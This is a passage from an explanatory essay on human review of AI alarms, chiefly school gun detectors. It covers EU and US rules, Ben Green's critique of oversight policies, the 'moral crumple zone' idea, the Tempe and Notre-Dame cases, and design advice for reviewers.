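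The EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Designers of a cancel button therefore face a future legal duty with little official detail on how to meet it.

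### American rules

The United States has no general federal law like Article 14. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide human oversight and a suitable fail-safe for AI with a high impact on safety or rights. That instruction doesn't bind school districts or county dispatch centres, which make most of the decisions about gun alerts and 911 calls.

Some of the clearest American rules on human checks are for burglar alarms. Florida requires monitoring companies to phone the property before asking for police, and to try another method if nobody answers, with exceptions for some alarms. Salt Lake City has had a stricter rule since 2000, under which police generally don't respond to a burglar alarm until somebody at the scene, usually a private guard, has confirmed a problem. The city reported that dispatches to these alarms fell by about 90%.

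Salt Lake City's rule is procedural, but it governs the police dispatcher, who handles nearly every request for a patrol car, so a homeowner who misses a cancellation can't undo it by phoning in the same unverified alarm. The rule would be a poor model for gun alerts, because people could die while police wait for a guard to confirm a shooter.

American authorities have paid more attention to which AI weapon detection systems schools buy than to what happens after an alert. In 2024, Kansas legislators passed a $5 million grant plan for gun detection software. The Associated Press reported that the software had to recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm and be in use in at least 30 states, conditions that seemed to favour a single company, ZeroEyes. These conditions cover a product's range and popularity but don't ensure that a cancelled alert stays cancelled.

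In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes walk-through weapon scanners, of exaggerating how well its product distinguished weapons from harmless objects. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. These terms protect buyers from misleading advertising, but a school that mishandles alerts from an honestly advertised detector can still cause a needless police stop.

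Otherwise, the standard of care comes largely from court cases, such as the San Francisco ruling on plate readers and, possibly, the Kenwood lawsuit. Courts can compensate people and discourage careless practices, but they usually act years after the event. A state could act sooner by requiring schools to name their reviewers, delay wider notifications until the review is over, and test the reviewers and the delay in drills before the system goes into use.

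### Can people do what the law asks?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies of this kind. Some banned decisions made solely by software, others protected officials' discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people to catch and correct a system's errors, but Green argues that the evidence shows people can't do this reliably.

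He also argues that oversight policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can buy software it would otherwise have to reject, on the grounds that a person will catch the errors. When an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person and keep the software.

The evidence only partly supports the first argument. People do follow bad advice from machines, but how often depends on the task, their expertise and the time they have. Baltimore County's reviewers judged the Kenwood picture correctly in about two minutes. The legitimacy argument fits that incident better. Omnilert and the superintendent both defended the system by pointing to its human reviewers, although the reviewers' correct decision hadn't protected the students.

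Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people could oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. Nuclear regulators already require similar evidence when they make companies time their crews. A small school district couldn't afford a large study, but it could require a vendor to supply results from realistic drills, including how often reviewers dismissed pictures of real guns.

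### How the human becomes the scapegoat

An operator can also take the blame for a system that gave them little chance of success. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator shields the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone shields passengers from the force of a crash.

Chiodo and colleagues sort human-in-the-loop failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They find failures in every group in the Tempe crash. Yet only the safety driver faced criminal charges, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The company settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to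 hold it accountable in any way. But no trial examined Uber's decision to suppress the brakes.

When Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris caught fire in 2019, the employee watching the alarm panel was on only their third day in the job, according to The New York Times. The panel gave a cryptic description of the location, and a guard went to check the wrong building. Nobody called the fire service for about half an hour. Blaming the employee or the guard would overlook the alarm's design, which neither of them had chosen. It needed one person to decode the alarm and another to climb to the attic before anyone called for help.

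Chiodo and colleagues argue that European law encourages this outcome because it demands "effective" or "meaningful" oversight without specifying which arrangements qualify. They think oversight is inadequate if the person can only stop the machine or let it continue. They would prefer the machine to request the person's input repeatedly as it works, so that the person can see what it is doing and correct it.

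That advice suits a loan application better than a gun alert, because every extra question takes time. A reviewer with 60 seconds may be better off with one clear picture, a second camera and a stop button. Repeated consultation makes a decision easier to explain, but the paper acknowledges that it also makes the decision harder to attribute, because nobody can easily tell which of many exchanges caused a mistake. Alarm reviews involve so few exchanges that a timestamped log should keep this problem small.

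They look to British asbestos cases to decide who pays. Workers had developed a deadly cancer after several employers exposed them to the fibres, and nobody could show which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament soon changed the rule so that these victims could recover full compensation from any one responsible employer. Either approach would be fairer than blaming only the last person to touch the controls. The Kenwood students have sued the vendor, the county and individual officials together, so a court may have to consider how to divide responsibility among them.

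### The case for keeping a person

None of these critics shows that a machine should send the police without any human decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual reasons for keeping a human involved: people can take over when a system fails, catch wrong or discriminatory outputs, and preserve accountability and human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives.

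Context may be the strongest reason to have people review alarms. A gun detector could not have determined from the picture of a clarinet that it was dress-up day at the school in Oviedo. People can also recognise errors that designers didn't anticipate, as Petrov did when sunlight on clouds set off a missile warning, and see when a sound rule doesn't fit a case, as clinicians did in the Philadelphia drug trial.

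Accountability is a weaker reason for requiring a human reviewer unless that person has a real choice. A reviewer can explain to a court why a picture looked dangerous, while a classifier gives only a score. But if the picture was blurred and the reviewer had 20 seconds to decide, the explanation will mostly be about decisions the vendor and the school made months earlier.

Faas and colleagues use four conditions from earlier research that help distinguish these cases. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough information to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The Kenwood reviewers had the information to judge the picture but couldn't stop a phone call made outside their system. The Tempe driver could have braked but wasn't watching the road.

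Reviewers also need to stay motivated. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses and could concentrate on the marks most likely to be wrong. These were small design workshops, so they can't show that this approach catches more errors, but it could plausibly help someone who reviews hundreds of harmless pictures for every real gun. The software could highlight the object it classified as a weapon and list its common mistakes, so the reviewer knows where to look.
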